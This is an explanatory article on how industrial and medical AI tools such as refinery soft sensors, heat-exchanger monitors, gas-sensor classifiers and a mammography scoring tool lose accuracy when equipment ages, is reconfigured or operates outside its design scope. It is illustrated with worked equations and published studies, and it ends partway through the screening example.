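# How deployed AI tools fail when the plant or process around them changes

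## What is an AI tool's design scope, and how can the tool end up outside it?

Factories, power stations and hospitals use AI tools to estimate quantities that are hard to measure, predict equipment failures, flag abnormal readings or images and, in some places, adjust machinery directly. Most of these tools are statistical models. Engineers collect records of how a process behaved over some period, fit a model to them, test it and deploy it. The model's reliability then depends on the process still behaving as it did in those records. The *design scope* of a tool is the task, equipment, range of conditions and manner of use for which its makers built and tested it. *Misapplication* is use of the tool outside that scope, whether or not the user knows it. If the plant around a tool changes, proper use can become misapplication even though the tool's code is the same.

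### A purity estimate at an oil refinery

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judge that no other use of machine learning is more established in working chemical and biological plants. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, describe two soft sensors in use at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava.

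One of them serves a depropanizer, a distillation column that splits a mixture of nine light hydrocarbons. Molecules with three carbon atoms leave mostly at the top, those with four or five at the bottom. The refinery wants to know how much of the main impurity remains in the bottom stream. Only a laboratory can measure that, from a sample, so between samples the refinery calculates it:

$$\hat{y} = a_0 + a_1\,p + a_2\,T + a_3\,\frac{Q}{F}$$

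Here $p$ and $T$ are the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, $Q$ is the heat supplied there, $F$ is the flow of feed and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated concentration of the impurity. Fitting the model means choosing the four numbers $a_0$ to $a_3$ so that the estimates come as close as possible to the laboratory results. This method is linear regression, which *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, places at the simple end of the same family as very large trained models. The difference in size hardly matters here, because a network with millions of coefficients depends on its training records in the same way.

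The records for this column held 32,061 sets of online readings from more than two years of production between 2016 and 2019, but only 181 laboratory results, or about one for every 177 sets of readings. Mojto and colleagues removed 1,207 points that came from a shutdown, after checking with the unit's operators, and then discarded outliers. This is ordinary good practice, but it also partly determines the model's design scope, because a formula fitted to the remaining data has no basis for an estimate during a shutdown.

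In the usual process Lawrence and colleagues describe, engineers next fit the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. They then run it on the live plant for a while and compare its estimates with laboratory results. If it consistently does well, the plant uses the estimate as a measurement in a control loop, where a controller adjusts the process to keep the estimated value on target. The project team then hands the application to the panel operator, who uses it from day to day.

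The refinery's other soft sensor was already in daily use. It estimated the quality of a gasoil product from a single pressure-corrected temperature, and the operators had good experience with it. Then operating conditions and feedstock changed. The formula stayed the same, but its estimates now differed from the laboratory values by a significant margin, and the plant's managers were unsure why.

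### Static models and models that keep learning

The parameters of a *static model* stay fixed after deployment, while a *continuously learning* model keeps adjusting its parameters using data from operation. Adelard grants that continuous learning suits applications whose inputs change slowly. But showing that such a system is safe requires showing that every behaviour it might later learn is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. Its report for the regulator therefore mostly assumes models that engineers train once, before deployment.

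The popular way to maintain a soft sensor is bias updating. When a laboratory result differs significantly from the estimate, the software shifts the constant $a_0$ to close the gap and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Engineers can also refit the whole model. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on training soft sensors, distinguishes refitting on a daily or weekly schedule from refitting on a trigger, such as a sustained rise in the residuals (the measured values minus the values the model predicted). *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) reviews another approach, which runs several models side by side and changes the weight of each in the combined estimate. A model whose weight falls to zero no longer affects that estimate.

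All these methods need reference measurements, which are trusted, independent measurements such as laboratory samples. Lawrence and colleagues put the usual interval at one sample per eight-hour shift or one per day, so even an adaptive soft sensor cannot adjust to a changed relation before the next sample. Adaptive designs also make up less than a third of the soft sensors in the research literature that Lawrence and colleagues collected for 2015 to 2023.

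### What a statement of design scope should contain

Whichever kind of model a plant runs, someone has to be able to look up what it is for. For the depropanizer sensor, a usable statement would cover these points:

- Its purpose, which is to estimate one impurity in one stream to within a stated error. Detecting faults from the same number would be a different task. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) describes how a soft sensor's error can change when the process moves to another operating mode, so that staff diagnose a fault where there is none.
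- The equipment: this column with these instruments, and not depropanizers in general. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, who work for the automation company ABB, point out that a plant's engineers adapt each machine to its own purpose, so nobody can simply pool data from machines of the same type.
- Input ranges, including combinations. A reading can have an ordinary temperature and an ordinary heat supply and still pair them in a way that never occurred in the training data. A list of minimum and maximum values would miss this.
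- Operating modes. Normal production is in, at stated feed rates and with stated feedstocks; shutdown is out.
- The users: who reads the estimate, what they need to know to read it properly, and who takes the samples that check it.
- Authority over the plant. The number may appear on a screen for an operator to weigh, or it may drive a controller, and in that case the statement should give the limits within which the controller can act.

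A written statement of a tool's design scope goes out of date like any other plant document. Tan and Hoffmann remark that companies overhaul factories every couple of years without updating the engineering data, and give this as one reason to use data-driven models. It is also a reason to doubt that the recorded scope describes the current plant.

### Input shift and concept drift

Probability notation gives an exact way to say what has changed when a tool leaves its scope. Let $X$ stand for the inputs, as the instruments show them, and $Y$ for the true outcome, here the real concentration of the impurity. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and the product rule splits it in two:

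$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The factor $P(X)$ describes how often different input values occur. The factor $P(Y \mid X)$ describes how likely each outcome is for a given input, which is the relation engineers want the model to capture.

*Input shift* is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose demand rises and the refinery runs the column near its maximum feed rate for months, where most of the training data came from middling rates. Any given set of readings still goes with the same impurity as before. But a straight-line formula is only an approximation, and the fitting made it a good one where the data were dense. If $e(x)$ is the average squared error at inputs $x$, the overall error is

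$$\sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

and while no single $e(x)$ has changed, the weight has moved to inputs where $e(x)$ is large. A model that happened to fit well everywhere would lose little or nothing.

*Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same inputs now correspond to different outputs. Suppose the refinery switches to a feed with more five-carbon molecules. Heavier mixtures boil at higher temperatures, so if the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column are the same as last month, the liquid there must contain more of the light material that should have left at the top. The formula still gives last month's answer, but the product is less pure than the screen shows.

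The laws of distillation are the same in both months. What changed is a quantity for which the formula has no input. Mojto and colleagues note that the mixture has too many degrees of freedom for the plant data to determine its composition. With $Z$ for the composition of the feed,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X)$$

and a new mix of feeds alters the left-hand side even though the physics, $P(Y \mid X, z)$, stays put. So "the process has changed" need not mean that anything in the column works differently.

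Engineers need different data to fix the two problems. After an input shift, the old records are still true, and engineers need to add records from the new conditions. Concept drift means the old records no longer describe how the process behaves, so including them in the training set makes the new model worse. Real changes often cause both problems at once, which may be part of why Slovnaft's managers could not say what had gone wrong with the gasoil sensor.

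### Where the changes come from

*Ageing* is the gradual change of equipment and instruments in service. *Reconfiguration* means that people replace, upgrade or rearrange equipment. *Changed working practices* alter how people run the equipment but not the equipment itself. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), a paper on correcting soft sensors in service, lists four reasons a validated sensor can stop matching the real process: sensor drift, feedstock changes, equipment maintenance and a switch of control policy. Sensor drift is ageing, and a switch of control policy is a change in working practices. Maintenance counts as reconfiguration when the part installed differs from the part removed. Feedstock changes fit less neatly, but they probably belong with working practices because someone decides what to buy.

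According to the same paper, new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, and in the meantime the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production scheduling.

### Why the numbers stay plausible

A soft sensor outside its scope seldom fails visibly. The formula above gives a number for any pressure, temperature and heat ratio, without indicating whether those inputs fall within the range of the training data. As long as the inputs stay roughly within their usual limits, so does the output. Lawrence and colleagues list estimates outside the operational range as one symptom of a poor soft sensor, and a dead instrument or a broken data link can produce those. But a moderate change in the feed will usually produce an ordinary-looking number that is somewhat wrong.

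A control loop makes the error harder to see. Suppose the estimate is lower than the true impurity by $b$. The controller holds the estimate at its target $c$, so the true impurity settles at $c + b$. The screen would show the product as steady and exactly on target for any moderate value of $b$.

Only a reference measurement exposes the gap, and at the depropanizer those came less than once every four days on average. Bias updating can then hide the gap again. If the true relation between temperature and impurity has become steeper, a new $a_0$ corrects the estimate only for the conditions of the latest sample. The error returns as soon as the column's operating conditions change, and staff may mistake the next correction for routine upkeep. Mojto and colleagues treat the frequency of such corrections as a measure of how often plant conditions change, and they observe that operators trust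 a sensor more when it needs few corrections.

Plant staff also cannot count on the software to warn them. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) caution that an algorithm may meet an operating scenario outside its training without triggering any alarm. People then have to notice the problem themselves, and small deviations from normal are difficult to spot even for people who know the process well.

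### How common these tools are, and what they can touch

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator for workplace safety, has a collection of examples of AI use in industry, though nobody has a census. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked HSE staff to enter the uses they knew of in a database, and ran an anonymous survey, mainly through LinkedIn, from August to November 2024. They discarded 47 of the 294 entries as duplicates, wish lists, complaints about AI or otherwise invalid. The remaining 247 use cases covered 14 sectors, and 150 of them came from the survey.

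A text classifier sorted the descriptions into broad groups, and was right about 84% of the time on a sample of 100. Health and safety management made up 25.9% of the cases, and much of that was drafting risk assessments and similar documents. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0%, or about 52 cases, though that group includes quarry vehicles and warehouse forklifts as well as process plant. A third of the cases fitted no group.

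These percentages are shares of the examples that people sent in, and they can't be converted into shares of factories. The respondents selected themselves, their knowledge of AI varied considerably, and Chambers and colleagues state that the sample is not statistically representative. The survey is also two years old. Still, it establishes that companies in many sectors already let AI act on equipment.

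*AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes figures on how much authority AI tools have over control systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% can write data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could.

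The "did not know" figure is the more troubling of the two. A typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation equipment vendor, and the SANS report finds that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands. At such a site, nobody could fill in the last line of a statement of design scope. The figures warrant some caution because Help Net Security gives no sample size and the survey had a commercial sponsor. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a similar gap from a vendor-sponsored survey on AI for industrial cybersecurity, in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed where AI decisions might affect the physical process, the safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

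A tool without write access can also influence the process. Markussen and colleagues observe that systems once considered merely advisory have become more critical as companies base more of their decisions on software output.

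## How does ageing equipment make a sound model wrong?

Ageing has no start date to look back to, unlike a pump replacement or a new shift routine, which somebody decides on. It also depends less on years in service than the word suggests. HSE's *Plant ageing*, a research report on equipment that holds hazardous fluids or pressure, treats ageing as a matter of what a site knows about the condition of its equipment and about what speeds up or slows its decay. In this sense, a two-year-old heat exchanger on dirty water can be more aged than a thirty-year-old one that the site inspects and cleans. Slides from UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, quote the report's definition, under which plant ages through deterioration or obsolescence "in its integrity or functional performance".

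Ageing equipment makes a model wrong when it loses functional performance, meaning that it still works but does its job less well than it did in the training data. A plant can also lose integrity, the ability to hold its contents in, without any model going wrong. Gyenes's *Ageing of hazardous installations* describes a refinery pipe that ruptured after corrosion had removed 90% of its wall over 35 years. Thinning like that need not alter any flow, temperature or pressure reading, so a model of the unit could have stayed accurate until the pipe burst. An accurate model is therefore poor evidence that the plant is sound. HSE's *Plant Ageing Study* attributes 96 major-accident leaks in Europe between 1980 and 2006 to ageing plant, which is 28% of all those in the European database. Eleven people died in them.

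### A fouled heat exchanger

Fouling is the build-up of deposits on a surface. Take an exchanger in which steam at 150 °C heats a stream that enters at 30 °C. The stream has a heat capacity flow of 10 kW/K, meaning that 10 kW warms it by one degree. The exchanger's heat-transfer capacity, $UA$, is the heat that passes through the tube walls for each degree of difference between steam and stream. As the stream warms, that difference shrinks and the heating slows, so the gap to the steam temperature closes exponentially along the tubes:

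$$150 - T_{out} = (150 - 30)\,e^{-UA/10}$$

which rearranges to

$$T_{out} = 30 + 120\left(1 - e^{-UA/10}\right)$$

With clean tubes, $UA$ is 10 kW/K and the stream leaves at 105.9 °C. When deposits have reduced $UA$ to 7 kW/K, the stream leaves at 90.4 °C.

Suppose engineers trained a model on a year of records from the clean exchanger, with inlet temperature, flow and steam temperature as its inputs, and it learned the relation perfectly. It still predicts 105.9 °C, which is now about 15 °C too high. Every input is within its training range, and may well be at its most common value, so a check for unusual inputs would find nothing. The model has no input for $UA$, which did not matter while $UA$ was constant. This is pure concept drift, caused by a change in $UA$ here, as it was by feed composition at the Slovnaft depropanizer.

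Few plants would just let the outlet temperature fall. If a controller holds it at 105.9 °C by raising the steam pressure, the steam has to reach about 181 °C. The outlet reading then looks normal, and the ageing shows up in the steam temperature, which is an input to the model. A model with the clean exchanger's exact physics would predict an outlet temperature of about 125 °C from steam that hot, so its error grows to 19 °C. However, the steam temperature may now be outside the training range, which a range check could detect.

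This kind of compensation can be large. In *Predicting the performance of an industrial furnace*, Galeazzi, de Fusco and colleagues (2024) report that a furnace at an Italian oil re-refining plant burned about 40% more methane at the end of a run than at the start to heat the oil to the same temperature. Operators also compensate by hand. In *Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods*, Bogojeski, Sauer and colleagues (2020) give the example of staff who raise a reactor's temperature to maintain its output as the catalyst loses activity.

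### When the instruments age

A model can also go wrong while the process stays exactly as it was, because the instruments that feed it have changed. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, list poisoning of the sensor surface, changes in the environment, ageing and mechanical wear as causes. For the exchanger, the possibilities look like this (all in °C):

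| What has aged | True outlet | Outlet reading | Model's estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes fouled, $UA$ = 7 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 105.9 | about −15 |
| Inlet thermometer reads 3 °C high | 105.9 | 105.9 | 107.0 | −1.1 |
| Outlet thermometer reads 3 °C low | 105.9 | 102.9 | 105.9 | −3.0 |

If the inlet thermometer is faulty, the model works correctly but from a false reading. Only about a third of the 3 °C error reaches the estimate, because the model also calculates less heat transfer for a warmer inlet. When the fault is in the outlet thermometer, the model's estimate is right and the measurement is wrong, so retraining the model on those measurements would make it less accurate.

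All three residuals are negative, so neither their sign nor their size is enough to identify the cause. Early in the fouling, when $UA$ has dropped to about 9.3, the residual is −3 °C, the same as for the faulty outlet thermometer. Staff need another measurement, such as steam consumption, to tell the two apart. The fully fouled exchanger transfers about 604 kW instead of 759 kW, so it condenses roughly a fifth less steam, whereas a drifting thermometer doesn't change steam consumption. Checking the outlet thermometer against a reference thermometer would also identify the cause.

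Some tools produce no residual in normal use because nobody measures the outcome independently. For example, when dust settles on the lens of a camera that inspects parts for scratches, contrast falls, faint scratches disappear from the image and the model passes more parts. The reject rate falls as if production had improved, but the parts are no better, and a clean image is now weaker evidence that a part is unscratched. The plant will find out only if somebody inspects a sample of the passed parts by other means.

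### Three years of gas-sensor readings

*Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, by Alexander Vergara and colleagues, introduced the data that researchers have used most to measure this effect in chemical sensors. At the University of California San Diego, the team exposed one array of 16 metal-oxide sensors to six pure gases over 36 months between 2007 and 2011. Each sensor's resistance changes when a gas reaches its heated surface, and the model must identify the gas from the pattern across the array. The *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) contains 13,910 measurements in ten chronological batches. A computer controlled the gas supply throughout, so a lasting change in the pattern for a given gas and concentration suggests that the sensors themselves have changed.

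The repository lists accuracies of 98.9% to 100% for a standard classifier trained and tested on data from the same batch. In *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, Liu and Tang (2013) instead trained on the first five batches and tested on the last five. Every method they compared became less accurate as the gap between training and use grew, though their own declined more slowly than the others.

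Schaller and colleagues tested 18 methods on the same split in 2025. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. They also scored several of the methods by ten-fold cross-validation, the usual test, which divides the records into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine both scored 0.98 in cross-validation, but only 0.56 and 0.43 when trained on the early batches and tested on the later ones. No existing method scored above 0.60 on that split. The team's own system, which automatically searches for a good combination of models, scored 0.76.

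The difference between 0.98 and 0.56 comes mostly from the method of testing. Cross-validation mixes the months together, so nearly every test measurement has close neighbours in the training data, taken when the sensors were in the same condition. A plant that tests a soft sensor on a random sample of its own records will get a similarly inflated figure. Training on older records and testing on newer ones gives a fairer figure.

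The drop is probably larger than ordinary wear alone would cause. *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) reports that the experimenters exposed the array to other chemicals between batches, and Schaller and colleagues mention a deliberate five-month gap meant to cause contamination. Batches three to five also contain no toluene, one of the six gases, so a classifier trained on the first five batches learns to recognise it only from the earliest months' readings, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy. A plant's thermometers and pressure gauges should also drift far less than these metal-oxide gas sensors.

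Drift can raise a test score as well as lower it. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* examines a different dataset from Vergara's group, recorded in a wind tunnel. It reports that the experimenters recorded the gases in separate blocks of time, and that the sensors' readings before any gas arrived were largely enough to identify which gas came next. A classifier could therefore score well by using drift to recognise the period. The same could happen at a plant that made one product only while its sensors were new and another only after they had aged.

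### A model that learns decay as normal

Continually updating a model on recent data can help it handle slow change, depending on the tool's purpose. In condition monitoring, such updating can defeat that purpose entirely.

Suppose the exchanger's $UA$ falls by 0.01 kW/K a day, from 10 to 7 over 300 days. The outlet temperature drops by 0.04 °C a day at first and 0.06 °C a day by the end. A monitoring tool raises an alarm when the outlet is more than 3 °C from its expected value. With a static model trained just after cleaning, the alarm goes off on about day 66.

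Now replace the static model with one that takes the average of the previous 30 days as its expected value, with the other inputs constant. If the temperature falls by $s$ degrees a day and the averaging window is $W$ days long, the residual settles at

$$-\,s\,\frac{W+1}{2}$$

because the average lags the present by about half the window. For this exchanger that gives between −0.7 and −0.9 °C. The alarm never sounds, though by day 300 the outlet is 15 °C colder than it was. The fouling would have to run more than three times as fast before the tool reported anything. Shortening the window, which makes the model more up to date, makes this worse.

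The adaptive model estimates tomorrow's outlet temperature much better than the static model, with an error below 1 °C instead of 15 °C. It does so by learning the decay as normal, which makes it unsuitable for detecting decay. Bias updating has the same effect, since each new value of the constant absorbs a little more of the fouling. Engineers can still see the fouling by adding up the corrections, which come to about −15 °C. They can also keep an unchanged copy of the model from the last cleaning and compare the plant with that. A third method is to calculate $UA$ from each day's readings and plot it, but this requires accurate thermometers. An outlet thermometer that read 2 °C low would turn a true $UA$ of 7.0 into 6.7.

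*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) describes a network for electronic noses, which identify gases or odours from sensor arrays. The network's classifier first learns from labelled data. The network then adjusts itself after every measurement without further labels, treating its strongest response as the correct one. It is designed to cope with gradual drift, abrupt changes and failed sensors, and in simulations on real drift data it classified gases more accurately than the baseline methods. Because the adjustments are meant to stop sensor wear from affecting the output, a site would need a separate check to know when to replace its sensors. A network that learns from its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes, and Dong and colleagues name accumulated model errors as a weakness of earlier classifiers that adapt to drift.

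Subtracting an earlier reading from the current one is a simpler way to remove drift. *LDAC-Net* (2026), a paper on low-cost gas sensors, notes that this suppresses slow drift but discards the absolute level of the signal, which carries information about the substance. In the exchanger, the daily difference is about 0.05 °C, too small for any plant thermometer to distinguish from noise, so the 15 °C loss can be seen only in the absolute level.

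### Forecasting the ageing itself

If decay follows much the same course after every cleaning, engineers can account for it by adding the time since cleaning, or the total flow since then, as a model input. The relation between inputs and outcome then becomes stable again.

Bogojeski and colleagues tested this on a large BASF reactor in which gas flows through tubes packed with catalyst. Carbon deposits, or coke, build up on the catalyst and obstruct the gas, so the pressure drop across the reactor rises. Operators burn the coke off when the pressure drop reaches around 70 mbar, every four to seven days. Some residue always remains, and the plant replaces the whole catalyst charge every 6 to 24 months. The data covered seven years and three catalyst charges, with 327 usable cycles of coking and burning. The team trained five kinds of model on the 256 cycles from two charges and tested them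 on the 71 cycles from the third. Starting about a day into a cycle, each model had to forecast the pressure drop for the rest of that cycle. The inputs included the planned temperatures and flows, the hours since the last burn-off and the total feed over the life of the catalyst.

On the third charge, the average error was 4.7 mbar for linear regression, 4.5 for an ordinary neural network and 8.8 for kernel regression, a flexible curve-fitting method. It was 2.8 for each of two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state forward from hour to hour. This memory helps because coking depends on past conditions. In a heat exchanger, for instance, bad conditions early in a cycle can leave small patches of coke that have no visible effect at first but speed up further build-up days later.

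An error of 2.8 mbar against a limit of 70 is good enough to help plan maintenance. But on the new catalyst charge, the ordinary network's error was three times its error on the charges it was trained on, and kernel regression did worse than always guessing the average. On average, all five models underestimated the steep rise at the end of the test cycles, so a plant that relied on them would have tended to schedule its burn-offs too late. The better of the recurrent networks explained 59% of the variation on the third charge, compared with 99.7% on simulated data from a different process, with 2,153 cycles and almost no noise. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap is due to the new catalyst and how much to noise and the smaller amount of data.

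The choice of inputs can also make a model's past performance misleading. If operators raise the temperature to offset a catalyst's decay, the temperature record already reflects that decay. Bogojeski and colleagues warn that a model given such an input can score well on past data and then do worse in use, when nobody yet knows what adjustments the operators will have to make.

Galeazzi and colleagues had much less data, from a single 67-day run of the furnace mentioned above, where coke forms inside the tubes. Staff blew the coke out with steam on days 36 and 44. The team fitted curves to methane use, pressure drop and tube temperature, with time as the only input. They refitted the curves every day and extended them forward. They compared a polynomial with Gaussian process regression, which fits a more flexible curve and gives a band of uncertainty around it.

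Before the cleanings, the Gaussian process and the polynomial predicted methane use about equally well, with average errors near 20 cubic metres an hour for forecasts made on day 35. For forecasts made on day 52, after both cleanings, the average error was 14 cubic metres an hour for the Gaussian process and 60 for the polynomial. The Gaussian process's predictions of the furnace's state at shutdown settled to within about 1 bar for pressure drop 29 days ahead, within 10 °C for tube temperature 17 days ahead, and within about 30 cubic metres an hour for methane use 15 days ahead.

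These lead times are less impressive than they sound. The 29-day lead time counts from day 38, before the second steam cleaning, when nobody could have known that the forecast had settled. The team concede that one of their closest long-range matches might be chance. Early in the run, the method predicted a shutdown between days 110 and 120, far later than the actual one. Each cleaning also broke the trend. When the team discarded the older data and started again after day 36, they got no coherent forecast until after day 48, when the second cleaning had already happened.

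Forecasting equipment decay works when the decay runs in regular cycles and the training data contain many of them. Bogojeski and colleagues add that the decay must show up in a measurable quantity that recovers after maintenance, and that the recorded operating conditions must drive it. They exclude sudden failures, such as a flawed pipe bursting, and suggest simpler models when the data contain fewer than about 100 cycles. The BASF reactor produces that many in under two years, but an exchanger that is cleaned once a year would take about 100 years.

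A new mechanism of decay is harder to handle, because more data on the old mechanism does not help. Suppose the exchanger has always fouled with mineral scale, and the model has learned how scale grows. Then a leak upstream lets oil into the stream, and a sticky film forms on the tubes within days. The time since cleaning and the total flow are still normal, so the model predicts the usual date for the next cleaning. The measured outlet temperature will diverge from the forecast, and staff can see that something new is happening, unless the model has already updated itself on data collected since the leak.

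## What happens to a model when equipment is replaced, upgraded or rearranged?

When a model goes wrong after a plant swaps a motor or reroutes a pipe, it is often hard to connect the failure to the change, even though someone knows the date of the work. The technician who makes the change may not know that a model uses the affected reading, and the operator who uses the model may not hear about the change. For the doctoral dissertation *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Technical University of Darmstadt), Jourdan (2024) interviewed 15 people who build, sell or manage machine learning for industry. Four of them named changes to the configuration of a machine or product as a cause of trouble they had met in practice. Most of the interviewees who had seen a model get worse after deployment said their teams usually fixed it only after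 production had suffered.

### What a change can alter

A model receives only the numbers that instruments, wiring and software produce from the plant's physical state. If $S$ is that state and $g$ is this measuring chain, the model's input is $X = g(S)$. A change to equipment can alter how often each state occurs, how the outcome depends on the state, or $g$ itself. If $g$ changes, a reading on an affected channel no longer corresponds to the same physical state as before.

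A change in $g$ counts as concept drift, since the same inputs now go with different outcomes. But it can be much cheaper to repair than a change in the process. The old records are still true, so if engineers know the new measuring chain $h$, they can convert each new reading into the one the old chain would have given,

$$X_{old} = g\left(h^{-1}(X_{new})\right)$$

and keep the model as it is. This works only if the new chain preserves everything the model needs.

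| Change | How often states occur | How the outcome depends on the state | What a channel means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved, or replaced with another type | Same | Same | Changed |
| Data channel renamed or rescaled | Same | Same | Changed |
| Bypass or recycle line added | Usually changed | Changed | Changed if a meter now measures a different part of the flow |
| Software update in a measuring device | Same | Same | Changed |
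| Machine moved on the shop floor | Changed if it gets different work | Changed if it runs differently in its new place | Changed if its sensors pick up new neighbours |
| Model copied to a sister plant | Changed | Usually changed | Usually changed |

When only the meaning of a reading changes, the distribution of the raw numbers usually changes too, but not always enough to trigger a range check. Suppose the steam-heated exchanger from the earlier example has clean tubes and an outlet at 105.9 °C. The model calculates the steam temperature from a transmitter that reports absolute pressure, which is 4.76 bar for steam at 150 °C. A technician replaces the transmitter with one that reports gauge pressure, which excludes the 1.01 bar of atmospheric pressure. The new transmitter correctly reads 3.75 bar, but the model converts that to a steam temperature of 141 °C and estimates an outlet of about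 100.4 °C, which is 5.5 °C too low. Adding 1.01 bar to every reading fully corrects the error.

In *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a safeguard that their company, Petuum, used in control software for cement plants. The supplier and the plant fill in a sheet that lists each data channel and its permitted range, and conventional control logic takes over from the model whenever a reading falls outside its range. This check would catch an inlet thermometer that switched to Fahrenheit and reported 86 instead of 30. It would probably miss the pressure transmitter at any plant that varies its steam pressure, and it would miss two swapped channels with similar values.

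New pipework is harder to classify, because its effect depends on where the meters are. Suppose the plant starts to return a fifth of the exchanger's output to its inlet, which raises the flow through the tubes from 10 to 12.5 kW/K. If $UA$ stays at 10 kW/K, the outlet temperature settles at 102.6 °C. If the inlet thermometer and flowmeter are after the mixing point, the result is input shift, because the model now receives an inlet temperature of 44.5 °C and the higher flow. A model with the exact physics would still predict the outlet temperature correctly, but one fitted to past data might not if its records include no such inputs. If the same meters are before the mixing point, the result is concept drift, because the inputs haven't changed and the model still predicts the old outlet temperature of 105.9 °C.

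A bypass can even reverse the sign of the error, depending on where the outlet thermometer is. If a fifth of the stream bypasses the exchanger and the flowmeter is upstream of the split, the thermometer would read 115.6 °C just before the two streams rejoin and 98.5 °C just after. The model's estimate is 105.9 °C in both cases, which is about 10 °C too low in the first and 7 °C too high in the second.

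### New parts on a milling machine

Jourdan lists factory layout and machine placement among the changes that a training set fails to capture, but he did not move a machine in any of his experiments. His literature review cites a paper that names layout-dependent vibration as a source of drift. This is plausible, since an accelerometer on one machine can pick up vibration from nearby machines through the floor. Jourdan did guard against a much smaller version of the problem by spreading fresh and worn cutters evenly over the workpiece, because vibration can vary with the position of the cut on a single plate. None of this measures how much moving a machine would degrade a model.

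Jourdan measured how replacing a part affected seven models that classified a milling cutter as fresh or worn from ten seconds of vibration. A small computer-controlled milling machine cut rows of pockets into aluminium plates while an accelerometer near the spindle recorded vibration 2,000 times a second. Jourdan trained the models with three cutters and tested them with two others on a different plate, so the tests already included ordinary variation between cutters. He then changed one thing at a time and repeated the test without retraining the models.

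| Condition | Average accuracy | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 98.5% | 95.4% and 100% |
| Plate slightly crooked, on a 0.2 mm piece of copper | 95.8% | 92.6% and 96.7% |
| Spindle motor of 1.65 kW instead of 1.4 kW | 83.4% | 77.8% and 88.1% |
| Cutter with three cutting edges instead of two | 55.1% | 44.0% and 77.4% |
| Feed rate 10% higher | 53.7% | 45.2% and 66.0% |

About half the recordings came from worn cutters, so guessing would score 50%, and the average model scored barely higher than that with the three-edged cutter. At the machine's 16,000 revolutions a minute, two edges strike the metal 533 times a second and three edges 800 times. A model that learned how wear changes the first pattern has not learned how it changes the second, which probably explains much of the drop. Changing the feed rate, which an operator can do without touching a tool, reduced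 accuracy as much as the new cutter did.

Accuracy near 50% also does not show which mistakes the models made. One neural network classified every reference recording correctly, but with the faster feed its accuracy was 47.8% and its F1 score for worn cutters was 0.099. If half the recordings came from worn cutters, these scores imply that the network recognised only about 6% of them and classified nearly all the rest as fresh, so a workshop relying on it would have had little warning of wear.

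The experiment used only two test cutters and one plate for each changed condition, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other machines. How the changes rank by effect is more useful, and part of that ranking is hard to guess in advance. Jourdan correctly expected the crooked plate to matter little and the cutter and feed rate to matter a lot. He also expected the new motor to matter little, but performance fell by 15 percentage points when it was installed.

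A second experiment in the dissertation shows why such comparisons need careful interpretation. On a full-size machining centre, eight models used the machine's own control signals to predict whether one feature of each milled pocket was within tolerance. They averaged 94.1% accuracy on pockets from the summer of 2020. About a year and a half later, the team repeated the trial with the same machine and the same design, and the average fell to 52.1%. Since 79% of the new pockets were within tolerance, a rule that passed every pocket would have been more accurate than any of the eight models. Jourdan attributes the decline to wear, the season and other accumulated changes, but cannot separate their effects. If the workshop had replaced a sensor during those months, the replacement would have looked like the cause. Attributing a decline to one replacement with any confidence requires knowing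 when it happened and, ideally, having data from similar machines that changed on other dates or not at all.

### A software upgrade in breast screening

This section uses medical cases because hospitals publish before-and-after figures and factories rarely do. Jourdan's review found that most studies of drift in manufacturing used fixed datasets or laboratory set-ups, and very few put a system into production.

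Between April 2016 and March 2019, the breast-screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, used five mammography machines of the same make and model. Researchers later ran a commercial AI tool on 55,916 of the screenings. The tool gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. Its maker had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including this manufacturer's, but had not evaluated it on this model. With the preset threshold of 0.1117, the tool would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

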